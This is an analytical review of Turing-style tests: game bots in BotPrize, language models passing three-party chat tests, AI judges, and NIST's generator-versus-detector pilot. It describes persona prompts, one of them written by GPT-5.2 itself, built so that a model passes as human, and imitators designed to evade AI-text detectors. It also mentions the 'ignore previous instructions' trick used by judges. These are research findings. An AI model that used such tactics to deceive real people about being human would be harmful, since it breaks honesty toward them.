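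*UTˆ2*, a paper by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, one of the competing teams, gives the full 2010 ratings. On average, the seven people were judged human 50% of the time and the five competing bots 22%. If people and bots had been equally common, a single verdict would have been right about 64% of the time. Combining all the verdicts on each player was much more accurate and ranked every person above every competing bot.

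The game's stock bot scored 35.4%, according to Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's *Botprize 2010*. It beat every imitator built for the contest and finished just behind the lowest-rated person.

### Two bots above 50%

In 2012 two bots crossed the threshold, MirrorBot with 52.2% and UT^2 with 51.9%. The next entrant scored 36.0%, and the human players averaged 40%. UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* reported that UT^2 had been more humanlike than half the people it competed against. Both bots showed overshoot, meaning that judges called them human more often than they did the real people. Overshoot also occurs in conversations with language models.

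The ratings rest on very few verdicts. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's *BotPrize 2012 Champion* gives 23 for MirrorBot and 27 for UT^2, so the percentages must come from 12 and 14 "human" verdicts respectively. With one fewer "human" verdict each, the bots would have scored 47.8% and 48.1%, and nobody would have won. A 95% interval for MirrorBot would run from about 33% to 71% even if all the verdicts were independent, which they probably were not, because a handful of people judged the same bots repeatedly. The two winners' combined 26 out of 50 is not clearly above the human players' 40%, although Risto Miikkulainen, who led the UT^2 team, said the result was "not a fluke".

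A separate contest that year had largely the same rules and many of the same bots and people. Machine Learning in Games' *Turing Test* reports that the top bot in that contest was rated only 21% and the top human 40%. A bot's rating evidently depended heavily on the particular contest.

The technology site Gizmodo objected that people should have scored 100%, and that a score of 40% showed the judges had failed. The averages support this. The six entrants averaged 34%, so with equal numbers of people and entrants, a single verdict would have been right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

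The mix of players may also have lowered the humans' ratings. GamesBeat's *How Unreal Tournament bots passed the Turing test* describes a final with four humans, four built-in bots and six entrants. If they all shared a match, each human faced ten bots and three other humans. A judge who could not tell them apart would then have been right 77% of the time by always answering "bot". UT Austin News describes roughly equal numbers of bots and humans, which would make this effect much weaker.

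### What the winners copied

UT^2 chooses among eleven kinds of behaviour in a fixed order of priority. Getting unstuck comes first, because a character pressed against a wall is obviously a bot. To make the bot's movement look natural, the team recorded people walking through each arena with no opponents present. When the bot explores or gets stuck, it follows a nearby recorded path, so the method works only in arenas that have recordings. In the team's tests, the bot was stuck least when it used the recordings both to explore and to get unstuck.

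A neural network controls how the bot fights. The team started with simple networks and tested them in fights against the game's own bots. Over many generations, it made randomly altered copies of the best networks, favouring those that dealt more damage, took less damage and hit fewer walls. This selected for effective fighting, which can look inhuman, so the team added limits by hand. For example, the bot aims less accurately with distance and movement, and it cannot back into a wall. The team also copied a human weakness by making the bot chase particular enemies even when this was not in its interest.

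The other winner, MirrorBot, copied people during the match. In *MirrorBot*, Polceanu (2013) credits the bot's success partly to this mirroring. *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots* (Polceanu, Mora and colleagues, 2016) explains how it works. When MirrorBot meets an opponent that is not attacking it, it records the opponent's aim, steps, jumps, crouches, shots and choice of weapon. It then replays them as a mirror image while keeping a constant distance from the opponent. A short delay makes its response about as slow as a person's.

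MirrorBot stops considering an opponent for mirroring once that opponent fires a dangerous weapon at it. By 2012 the judging gun did no damage, so the ideal player to mirror was one who stood and watched or fired only that gun, as judges do. A judge who jumped to see how a stranger would react might well see the stranger jump back. MirrorBot therefore got some of its apparent humanity from the person judging it, which could not have happened if the judge had worked from a finished record.

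### Judges in the middle of a fight

The judging gun also changed how people played. Players in an ordinary match have little reason to stand near an opponent without fighting, but once correct judgments earned points, people often hung back and studied the others. The UT^2 team had overlooked this in 2010 and afterwards added a module that makes the bot watch opponents it has not yet judged, unless they threaten it. This made the bot more like the people in the contest, but not necessarily more like people playing the normal game.

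The judges' written comments from 2008 show how they reached their verdicts. One judge, who described himself as a bad player, beat an opponent and correctly concluded that it was a bot, reasoning that any human should have beaten him. Another judge suspected an opponent of being a bot because it kept tracking him while he was invisible. That opponent was a person who could probably see the judge's name, which the modified game displayed even above invisible characters.

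Judges also tended to distrust skill. The lowest-rated confederate seemed "too fast and perfect" to one judge, and another confederate lost credit for running in perfect circles. Bot makers exploited this by building in deliberate errors. Hingston found that skill and predictability were among the most misleading cues. Good tactics and adapting to an opponent were more reliable signs of a person. One judge found a way to evade pursuers that worked against bots, but people figured it out and countered it.

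A person who plays unusually well or oddly can therefore look like a machine. With only four to seven people in the baseline, one or two such players can shift the average substantially. Hingston had reduced this problem in 2008 by recruiting confederates of similar skill and telling the judges what to expect. That made the ratings easier to interpret, but it meant the bots had to resemble only a narrow group of young men.

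In *Assessing Believability* (2012), Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues argue that playing in a game distorts a judge's view of the other players. They prefer outside observers who compare and rank players, as non-expert bystanders did in the Turing Test track of the Mario AI Championship. However, a spectator, unlike a player, cannot try something on an opponent and see how it responds.

### Spectators and later tests

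BotPrize returned in 2014 and used both kinds of judge. Polceanu and colleagues report the average ratings:

| Judges | People | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the match | 16.6% | 12.8% |
| Spectators | 68.0% | 63.6% |

Judges in the audience gave both humans and bots humanness ratings about 51 percentage points higher than judges playing in the match did. With either kind of judge, humans scored only about 4 points higher than bots. A humanness rating is therefore hard to interpret unless people have been rated under the same conditions. The arena also mattered, since everyone in a low-gravity one spent most of the time gliding through the air and looked more like a bot.

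The final score was the mean of the two ratings, and none of the bots or the four people reached the 50% threshold. The best person scored 49.7%, and MirrorBot, unchanged since 2012, came second with 46.7%. Polceanu and colleagues argue for dropping the fixed threshold and comparing bots with people in the same setting. Polceanu wrote MirrorBot and so had an interest in this change, but the objection is sound because the people failed too.

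The 2014 ratings also hint that mirroring mainly impresses the person being mirrored. NizorBot, the runner-up among the bots, did not mirror anyone. Its makers had evolved its settings with advice from an expert player. Spectators rated it almost as human as MirrorBot, 71% to 73%, but players in the match gave it only 12%, against MirrorBot's 20%. The evidence is weak because the two bots differed in many other ways and a third bot, BotTracker, also got 20% from the players.

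Researchers have since run similar tests in other games, including Street Fighter and Ms. Pac-Man, and have worked on the judging method. In *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games*, Even, Bosser and Buche (2021) reviewed earlier procedures and found that they typically alter the game, as the judging gun did, which risks biasing the result. They developed a new protocol over three experiments. In *Discrete versus Ordinal Time-Continuous Believability Assessment*, Pacheco, Melhart and colleagues have judges rate a character continuously as they watch, instead of giving one verdict at the end. These ratings can show which moment gave a bot away, which a single percentage cannot.

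By 2025 researchers were also training programs to tell human players from bots using game data alone. These detectors do not have to fight while they judge, and a bot cannot fool them by copying their moves. But they are trained on particular bots and people, and a new bot may show none of the signs they learned to detect. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* recommends retraining detectors repeatedly, which would reduce this problem.

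## Turing tests with language models and human judges

Turing proposed testing machines through conversation, and organisers held public contests of this kind long before programs could converse well. The first Loebner Prize contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Shieber, who served as a referee, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

The prize committee knew that no program could pass Turing's original test, so it made the test easier. Each program and each human confederate discussed a single topic, and judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges, all members of the public, each talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes apiece. They ranked all eight from least to most human and marked the point in the ranking that they thought separated the programs from the people.

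On average, the judges ranked both people above every program. But they judged programs to be human in 8 of 60 verdicts, and five of those were for the winner, Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". The topic helped because non sequiturs hardly count against a program that is supposed to be whimsical, as they would against one discussing burgundy. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program, he suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but the rules did not allow this.

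Cynthia Clay, one of the two people, talked about Shakespeare, and three judges took her for a computer (two, according to Robert Epstein, who organised the contest). At least one judge reasoned that no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Clay did know far more than most people, but the judge was wrong to conclude that she was a computer. Judges of language models have since made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale.

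### A person and a machine side by side

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) returned to Turing's arrangement of one judge and two hidden players. The judge chats by text with two "witnesses" at once, a person and a machine, on a split screen that looks like a messaging app, then decides which is the person. The paper is the final version of their 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

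Other large tests had given the judge only one witness. In the online game Human or Not?, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a bot. *Who are you?* (2026) gives their accuracy as 68% overall and 60% against bots. A judge with two witnesses can compare them directly and knows that one is a machine, whereas a judge with one witness can compare it only with a general idea of how people talk and doesn't know how common the machines are. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, judges had identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

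Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. Chats lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

The imitators were three language models (GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B and GPT-4o) and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's words back into questions. ELIZA served as a check that judges could spot an obvious machine. The basic instruction told a language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also included the rules of the game and recent news.

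In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instruction. The model should play a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, is introverted and "always very chill", and it should not try very hard to seem human. It should never end a sentence with a full stop, usually write fewer than five words, use slang such as "ngl" in moderation, and not pretend to know much about the world.

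The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, so pure guessing would give 50%.

| Imitator | Students | Prolific workers | Overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% | 141 |
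| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% | 125 |

(The overall rates come from adding the two groups' games. Jones and Bergen give GPT-4o's as 21%.)

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. This is a weak standard, because almost any machine could pass in a small enough study. LLaMa with the persona passed among students at 45.4%, but with 108 games the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so the students may well have been better than chance at detecting it. GPT-4.5's result does not have this problem, because both groups picked it over the real person significantly more than half the time.

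### The persona's contribution

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's overall win rate fell by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18. GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA without it in either group.

Jones and Bergen argue that relying on a prompt does not undermine the pass, since every program needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That seems right, but it means the winning entrant was a model together with a character that people had written for it, a combination the researchers had picked after trying five prompts and seven models. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so.

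Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their planned experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it to write the role instruction itself. The model proposed a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who answers briefly, hesitates, forgets details and is sometimes inconsistent. It also listed things to avoid, including textbook structure, overly balanced arguments and constant friendly validation. With this instruction, the model passed a Turing test in Finnish.

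### What the judges went by

Judges in the three-party test rarely asked the kind of question Turing imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and some said they could "just tell".

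Judges were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or tried a standard trick for making a language model drop its role, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions, though these were not the popular approaches. It is unclear whether these methods work or better judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that training data contain plenty of text about being in love, so a model can imitate answers about it fairly easily.

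Lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable signs of a person. One judge correctly picked a witness who did not know something that "any AI should know". The same reasoning led judges to mistake Clay for a machine, and an AI with a persona can exploit it by claiming not to know things. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

### Why 73% is further from human than 50%

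GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% is evidence that it differs from people, even though it looks like a better pass than 50%. If the judges had seen no difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses, they would have picked each about half the time. They were right in only 27% of games, so reversing every verdict would have made them right in 73%. The judges were right about ELIZA in 77% of games. Their verdicts therefore separated GPT-4.5 from people almost as well as they separated ELIZA from people, but with the labels reversed.

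This is overshoot. The two winning bots in BotPrize also showed it, though on far fewer verdicts. Jones and Bergen attribute it to judges comparing each witness with their own ideas of a human and of an AI. A machine can fit a judge's idea of a human better than a real person does, or fit the judge's idea of an AI less well.

*Beyond pass or fail* contains a clear example of a judge using a real cue backwards, although the judge was GPT-4, not a person. People and GPT-4 each explained what was going on in short stories about irony, deception and misunderstanding. Zhao and colleagues then gave GPT-4 pairs of answers, one from each source. It did better than chance when asked to pick the machine's answer, but worse than chance when asked to pick the human's. The machine's answers tended to be longer, and GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer in both tasks.

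In 23 rounds of the Finnish study, human judges cited colloquial Finnish as the reason for their choice, and every time they treated it as a sign of the human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. Segersven and Henttonen write that language had been the most reliable giveaway in earlier experiments where people imitated members of other social groups. With GPT-5.2, it misled the judges because the model wrote more colloquially than many of the people.

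These judges evidently expected a human to be casual, terse and not very well informed, and an AI to be polite, formal and knowledgeable. Chatbots do tend to write that way by default, but these traits are a poor guide to identifying one that has been instructed to write differently. Relying on them can also lead judges to mistake people who write carefully or know a lot about Shakespeare for AIs.

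Jones and Bergen answer the charge that overshoot is a failure of imitation by arguing that real people also differ in how human they seem, so if two people competed as witnesses, one of them might also win most of the time. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. This is a good defence of any single chat, since some real teenager could easily have produced it. It is less convincing for the whole set, because GPT-4.5 played one character where the human witnesses were a varied group, and a judgement pooled over many chats would reveal that difference.

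The judges also had little chance to correct themselves, because they received no feedback after each round. In a two-sided tournament, a detector's maker who had seen a few dozen labelled chats could reverse the rule, and the persona that won 73% of games might then make the model easier to detect.

### Longer chats and newer models

To test whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of exactly 15 minutes with 205 Prolific workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. The median conversation had 22 messages.

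| Imitator | 5 minutes, Prolific | 15 minutes, Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 75.5% | |
| GPT-5, persona | | 59.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 64.7% | 55.6% |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 16.8% |

Both language models passed again, and GPT-5's overshoot was only just statistically significant. The two systems that played at both lengths did worse in the longer games. Neither drop is large enough by itself to rule out chance, but together they suggest that more time may have helped the judges somewhat. GPT-5's lower figure could be due to the extra time, the different model or both.

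Segersven and Henttonen expected Finnish judges to do better than American ones because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In May 2026, 36 participants played games of 30 to 100 minutes in which each judge sent questions to a person and GPT-5.2 and compared their answers. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

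That is close to chance, but with so few games the judges' true accuracy on decided cases could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The system also helped the model by giving it the length of the human's answer and asking it to match. Judges therefore could not use length, which had been a strong cue in the story experiment with GPT-4.

A much bigger study from October 2026, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including chatting, describing pictures and associating words. It included 72,191 tests and used 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges.

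### Reading someone else's interrogation

Turing wanted the judge to ask the questions, which in principle can only help. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) measured how much it helps in practice. First, 111 students played 616 games, each with a single witness that was a person, ELIZA or GPT-4o under one of several instructions. Then, in a "displaced" Turing test, 50 other students from the same pool each read 50 of the transcripts and gave their own verdicts. The researchers also ran an "inverted" test, in which a machine is the judge, by giving the transcripts to GPT-4o.

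| Judge | All witnesses | Human witnesses | AI witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 64% | 71% | 60% |
| Readers of transcripts | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 25% |

The readers were not significantly less accurate than the interrogators, although they could neither ask questions nor see how long a reply took. An earlier study by the same group had found a gap of 16 points, but its readers and interrogators came from different populations. Asking questions may still help, since the interrogators were 7 points more accurate on AI witnesses. The lack of a significant overall difference may mean that the interrogators did not know which questions to ask.

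When GPT-4o was told to write informally and make spelling mistakes, readers of the conversations also judged it to be human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for real people. A persona that fools the person it is talking to can fool onlookers too, which matters on social media, where far more people read an exchange than take part in it.

### Machines as judges

GPT-4o did poorly because it called 81% of the transcripts human. Stuart Watt proposed the inverted test in 1996 to examine a machine's everyday understanding of minds. A machine passes if it draws the same distinctions as human judges, including their mistakes, so it doesn't need to be highly accurate. GPT-4o also fell short of this standard, because it agreed with the human judges less than they agreed with one another.

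Newer models are much better detectors. Hager and colleagues took 557 pairs of chats from the three-party test and asked models from 2026 to pick the chat with the human in each pair. The figures for humans come from the original judges.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without persona | AI with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

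The persona made all three judges much less accurate, but only the people scored below chance. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text that relies on statistical patterns in the wording, was right on 89% of pairs, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. It did worst on ELIZA, which it identified only 59% of the time, while both language models identified ELIZA every time. Readers can easily tell that ELIZA is a machine, but its text lacks the statistical patterns of a modern language model.

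These results show that the human judges missed or misread plenty of evidence in the chats. But they do not show that current detectors can catch current imitators, because the best AI judges were released after the models they judged and may have been trained on those models' output. *Beyond pass or fail* used a judge and an imitator from the same generation and still found GPT-5 far better than people at recognising GPT-5's written answers, though GPT-5 wrote those answers without a persona and outside a conversation.

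Some other tests point the opposite way. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and 19 agents running on small open models met in anonymous group chats of four. After three minutes, everyone had to say who was human. People were 72% accurate and the models 47%.

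People identified 66% of the humans, but only half of the participants they called human were human. If these figures and the 72% accuracy all refer to verdicts on individual participants, about 28% of the participants they judged were human, and always answering "machine" would also have been right 72% of the time.

Walsh (2017) proposed a similar design in *The Meta-Turing Test* to discourage evasive chatbots. Walsh had in mind a program that persuaded a third of its judges in 2014 that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, largely by dodging their questions. In the Meta-Turing test, humans and machines all converse with and judge one another. To pass, a machine must regularly convince the humans that it is one of them and reliably identify the machines that the humans can identify. It does not have to recognise machines that fool the humans, because otherwise a program could go from passing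 to failing just because someone entered a better rival.

Each half is meant to discourage shortcuts in the other. A program that only evades questions learns little about its partner, and one that runs through a fixed list of test questions is easy to identify as a machine. Walsh also suggests conversations of about 30 minutes, at least a dozen humans and a dozen machines, and no pairings between programs by the same author. The last rule addresses a problem in the Caltech trial, where one person wrote both the winning imitator and the winning detector.

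In the students' games, GPT-4o with an informal persona would have met Walsh's first requirement but not the second. By 2026 a single model might meet both, but the studies above tested their best imitators and best judges separately.

### Small talk between strangers

The three-party test does give some evidence about social behaviour. Jones says in UC San Diego's account that models with the right instructions can show "the same tone, directness, humor and fallibility as humans". Bergen adds that they won by making mistakes as a person would, not by displaying knowledge. Most judges asked about ordinary life and feelings, so the models must have handled these subjects well enough to compete with real people for several minutes.

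It is harder to say how much of this comes from social skill and how much from the persona. The persona is a shy teenager who writes a few words at a time and doesn't want to impress, so short or unhelpful answers are in character, much as nonsense was for Weintraub's program. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot explain the wins, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with. But if judges rely on superficial cues, a trick that exaggerates those cues is enough to beat a real person. The Finnish judges' trust in colloquial language shows that this can happen.

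The chats also covered a narrow range of behaviour. The witnesses were strangers with nothing to share, trade or quarrel over, and their only goal was to seem human. Nobody had to keep a promise, remember last week's conversation or decide whether to give something up in order to cooperate. A model could pass the test and still play the repeated games of the Caltech trial quite differently from people.

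Shared experience may make imitation harder. The San Diego students were better judges than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students 69% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

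## NIST's trials of text generators and discriminators

In April 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a contest between text generators and detectors as the pilot for a series on generative AI. Programs competed on both sides, as at Caltech, but over several rounds. The detectors had only a finished text of 250 words or fewer, so they could not ask another question when something seemed odd, as a judge in a chat can. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, including entries up to January 2025.

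### Summarising the news

For each of 45 topics, a NIST assessor wrote a short statement of what a reader wanted to know and chose about 25 news articles. An imitator had to turn these into a summary of at most 250 words for an analyst who would use it to inform a decision. NIST (2024) required the process to be fully automatic, but entrants ran their own programs and submitted only the summaries, so NIST had to trust that they had followed this rule.

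Four people also summarised each topic, which gave a human baseline of 180 texts. Detectors received the summaries without the articles, so they could not check for invented facts or important omissions. They gave each summary a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning it was more likely to be machine-written. The pilot treated every text as entirely human or entirely machine-written.

In the first round, detectors judged summaries that NIST had made with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Outside teams then submitted imitations, which the detectors judged, and both sides then repeated these steps once. Each new test set included the previous one.

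| Detector round | Machine summaries | Human summaries | Machine share | New machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 40 | 62% | NIST's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| 2 | 430 | 100 | 81% | 27 outside entries, more from NIST |
| 3 | 1,503 | 180 | 89% | 21 outside entries, more from NIST |

Detectors therefore always went last. They saw their own scores but never learned which texts were machine-made. Imitators could see how well NIST's baseline detectors, including a program called RADAR, did against their summaries.

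### A few very active teams

The pilot drew 172 registrants, but only 6 imitator teams and 11 detector teams took part, and 4 teams competed on both sides. By the last round, 3 imitator teams and 6 detector teams were left. Each team could enter many times, so the pilot still collected 48 imitator entries and 348 detector entries.

In the final round, one company supplied at least 17 of the 21 new imitator entries. Including its 12 earlier entries, it produced at least 885 of the 1,503 machine summaries, or 59%. Another company supplied 92 of the 161 detector entries. About a third of all possible imitator-detector pairings were between these two companies' entries, so any average over pairings depends heavily on them.

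Iyer and colleagues left pairings of entries from the same team out of their second-round comparison, so an imitator could not benefit from its own team's detector, as the winner at Caltech may have done. In the pairs they single out from the final round, the two entries also came from different teams.

### Why NIST splits the Brier score

NIST calculates the Brier score separately for the two kinds of text. If p is the detector's score for a summary, then

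machine part = average of (1 − p)² over the machine summaries

human part = average of p² over the human summaries

An overall score is a weighted average of the two parts, which Iyer and colleagues call BrierT (for targets) and BrierN (for nontargets). NIST normally gives them equal weight.

The final test set shows why this is useful. The table below gives the scores of four hypothetical detectors that each return the same answer for every summary, so they cannot tell any two texts apart.

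| Answer to every summary | Ordinary Brier score | Machine part | Human part | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human) | 0.893 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.89 | 0.096 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 1 (machine) | 0.107 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Always answering "machine" earns a good score on the ordinary Brier measure because 89% of the summaries came from machines. The Caltech trial had the same loophole. Giving human and machine summaries equal total weight closes it, because no constant answer can then score better than 0.25.

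Detector entry 15, from an academic team, gave nearly every summary in the first round a score of zero or very close to it. The machine part of its Brier score against GPT-3.5 was 1.0000, the worst possible, and the human part must have been close to 0. Its AUC of 0.48 was about what guessing would give. If only one summary in a hundred had been machine-made, its ordinary Brier score would have been about 0.01, which looks nearly perfect. The two parts would still have been 1 and 0, so a reader could see that the detector labeled nearly everything as human.

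The split also shows who suffers from a detector's mistakes. These are the results of four entries against GPT-3.5:

| Detector entry | AUC | Machine part | Human part | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.996 | 0.017 | 0.051 | 0.03 |
| 34 | 0.921 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.929 | 0.057 | 0.234 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 0.482 | 1.000 | about 0 | 0.50 |

Entries 34 and 10 ranked the texts about equally well. But entry 10's human part is as bad as if it had scored every human summary 0.48, so it would be much riskier to use for judging people's work. Entry 12, which did best of the four, came from the same team as entry 15.

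An imitator can affect only the machine part, since the human part depends on how a detector treats the human summaries. The machine part is therefore a natural measure of how well an imitator deceived a detector, but it is a poor measure of how closely the imitator's summaries resemble human ones. If a detector gave every machine summary 0.1 and every human one 0.05, its machine part would be a poor 0.81, yet its AUC would be 1 because it scored every machine summary above every human one.

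### Two ways for an imitator to succeed

The original rules had a single definition of success for an imitator, which was to bring a detector's AUC close to 0.5 and its Brier score close to 0.25. After the pilot, Iyer and colleagues gave two:

- An imitator is **indistinguishable** if detectors give its texts the same range of scores as human texts. The AUC is then around 0.5.
- An imitator is **misleading** if detectors give its texts lower scores than human texts, and so rate them as more human than the real thing. The AUC is then below 0.5, and the machine part of the Brier score is close to 1.

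They connect the first definition with how far people can trust AI to do work that people normally do, and the second with national security, since an adversary might want text that gets past detectors. Both are reasonable things to measure, but their list of successful imitators includes any with an AUC of 0.5 or less, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. Neither definition requires a good summary. NIST listed many automatic measures of summary quality, but the published results don't use them.

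The pilot's most extreme pairing shows how different the two kinds of success are. Imitator entry 95, a set of ten summaries from an academic team, produced an AUC of 0.0083 and a machine part of 0.9999 against detector entry 474. The ten machine summaries and 180 human ones form 1,800 pairs, and this AUC is equivalent to the detector ordering 15 of them correctly. In nearly all the other pairs, the detector rated the human summary as more machine-like.

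The ten summaries deceived the detector about as well as possible, since it gave all of them a score of almost exactly zero, but they failed to imitate human summaries. If they had resembled the human ones, the detector would have rated them higher in some pairs and lower in others, and the AUC would have been near 0.5. With so few texts, chance could easily move the AUC by 0.1 or even 0.2, but not by 0.49.

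The ten summaries must therefore have had something in common that nearly all the human ones lacked. The detector's score tracked this property but with the labels reversed, and swapping them would have given an AUC of 0.9917. The topics cannot explain the result, because 40 of the human summaries were about the same ten topics. Iyer and colleagues do not say what the property was.

The same thing happened to a milder degree in the three-party Turing test, where judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. If each game is treated as one pair, that result is equivalent to an AUC of 0.27.

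Although entry 95 failed as an imitation, its deception could still do harm, because someone who relied on detector 474 would have accepted all ten summaries as human. Reversing every score might not fix the detector, since it would then get wrong any machine texts it had ranked correctly. Its maker would need labelled examples to learn which texts' scores should be interpreted differently.

### The same summaries before different detectors

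Three other detectors seemed to show that entry 95 was indistinguishable from human writing.

| Detector entry | Made by | AUC on entry 95 | Machine part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 439 | academic team | 0.5000 | 0.9996 |
| 397 | company | 0.4972 | 1.0000 |
| 412 | same company | 0.4856 | 0.9987 |
| 474 | same company | 0.0083 | 0.9999 |

The published figures for detector 397 make it possible to work out what it did. Its human part was 0.0056, which is 1/180. This is what a detector would get if it answered 1 for a single human summary and 0 for the other 179. Its machine part of 1.0000 means that it also answered 0 for all ten of entry 95's summaries. A tie counts as half a correct ordering, so the AUC should be

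½ × 179/180 = 0.4972

which is the published figure. The detector was not hesitating between human and machine. It was certain that all ten summaries were human, as it was for nearly every text that a person had written.

Detector 397 still performed well on some entries. On seven from another team, its AUC was 0.9972 and its machine part was 0, so it must have answered 1 for every summary in them. It misclassified other machine texts with complete confidence, but wrongly flagged only one human text in 180.

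An AUC near 0.5 therefore shows only that one detector found no difference. A single detector with an AUC far from 0.5 in either direction is enough to show that a difference exists, provided there are enough texts to rule out chance. Detectors 397 and 474 came from the same company, yet one separated the texts almost perfectly and the other found no difference between them.

Iyer and colleagues conclude that some imitators could deceive most detectors and that some detectors could catch almost all imitators. They show most of this in colour-coded grids but also list the most lopsided pairs in the final round. In 27 pairs won by the imitator, the detector had an AUC of 0.5 or less and a machine part of at least 0.99. That count overstates the variety of the imitators' wins, because eight of the pairs have identical scores and involve only two imitator entries and four entries from one detector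 team.

In another 41 pairs, the detector had an AUC of at least 0.995 and both parts of its Brier score were below 0.0125. Detector entry 409, a company's only submission in that round, accounts for 26 of these pairs. It almost perfectly separated human summaries from those of 26 of the roughly 50 imitator entries, including entries from five of the six outside teams and NIST's GPT-4 baseline. (The list of the 41 pairs has its two columns of submission numbers swapped, so the numbers here follow the appendix. For example, the list gives 397 as an imitator and 193 as a detector, and the appendix gives the reverse.)

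Several imitator entries appear in both lists:

| Imitator entry | Missed by detector | AUC | Caught by detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 baseline | 412 | 0.464 | 409 | 0.997 |
| 162 | 412 | 0.431 | 409 | 0.997 |
| 114 | 346 | 0.414 | 417 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 346 | 0.387 | 409 | 0.997 |
| 189 | 439 | 0.222 | 409 | 0.997 |

The most informative entry is 189, which had 45 summaries. With that many, an AUC of 0.222 is very unlikely by chance, so detector 439 had probably found a real difference between the AI and human texts but reversed the labels. Detector 409 could separate the same summaries from human ones with the labels in the right order.

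These cases support the Caltech rule that the best detector should rank the imitators. Averaging over all detectors would give entry 189 credit for beating detector 439, even though a better detector easily identified entry 189's text as machine-generated.

### Did the detectors improve?

Lee and Iyer (2025), in *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, counted a pairing as a win for the detector if its AUC was above 0.5 and its machine part was below 0.25. Detectors won 52% of pairings in the first round, 56% in the second and 76% in the third. Iyer and colleagues also found more AUCs close to 1 in each successive round. They take this as a sign that detectors generally improved, but note that the test sets differed.

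The rule for a win is too lenient because it ignores the human part of the Brier score. Suppose a detector gives every summary a random score between 0.6 and 1. Its machine part would be about 0.05 and its AUC would be above 0.5 about half the time, so it could expect to win about half its pairings. At a threshold of 0.5, it would also label every human-written summary as machine-written. Some real entries in the first round had human parts close to 1, and Lee and Iyer mention one that gave every text a score of 1. That entry could not win because its AUC was exactly 0.5, but with tiny random differences between its scores, it would have won some of the time.

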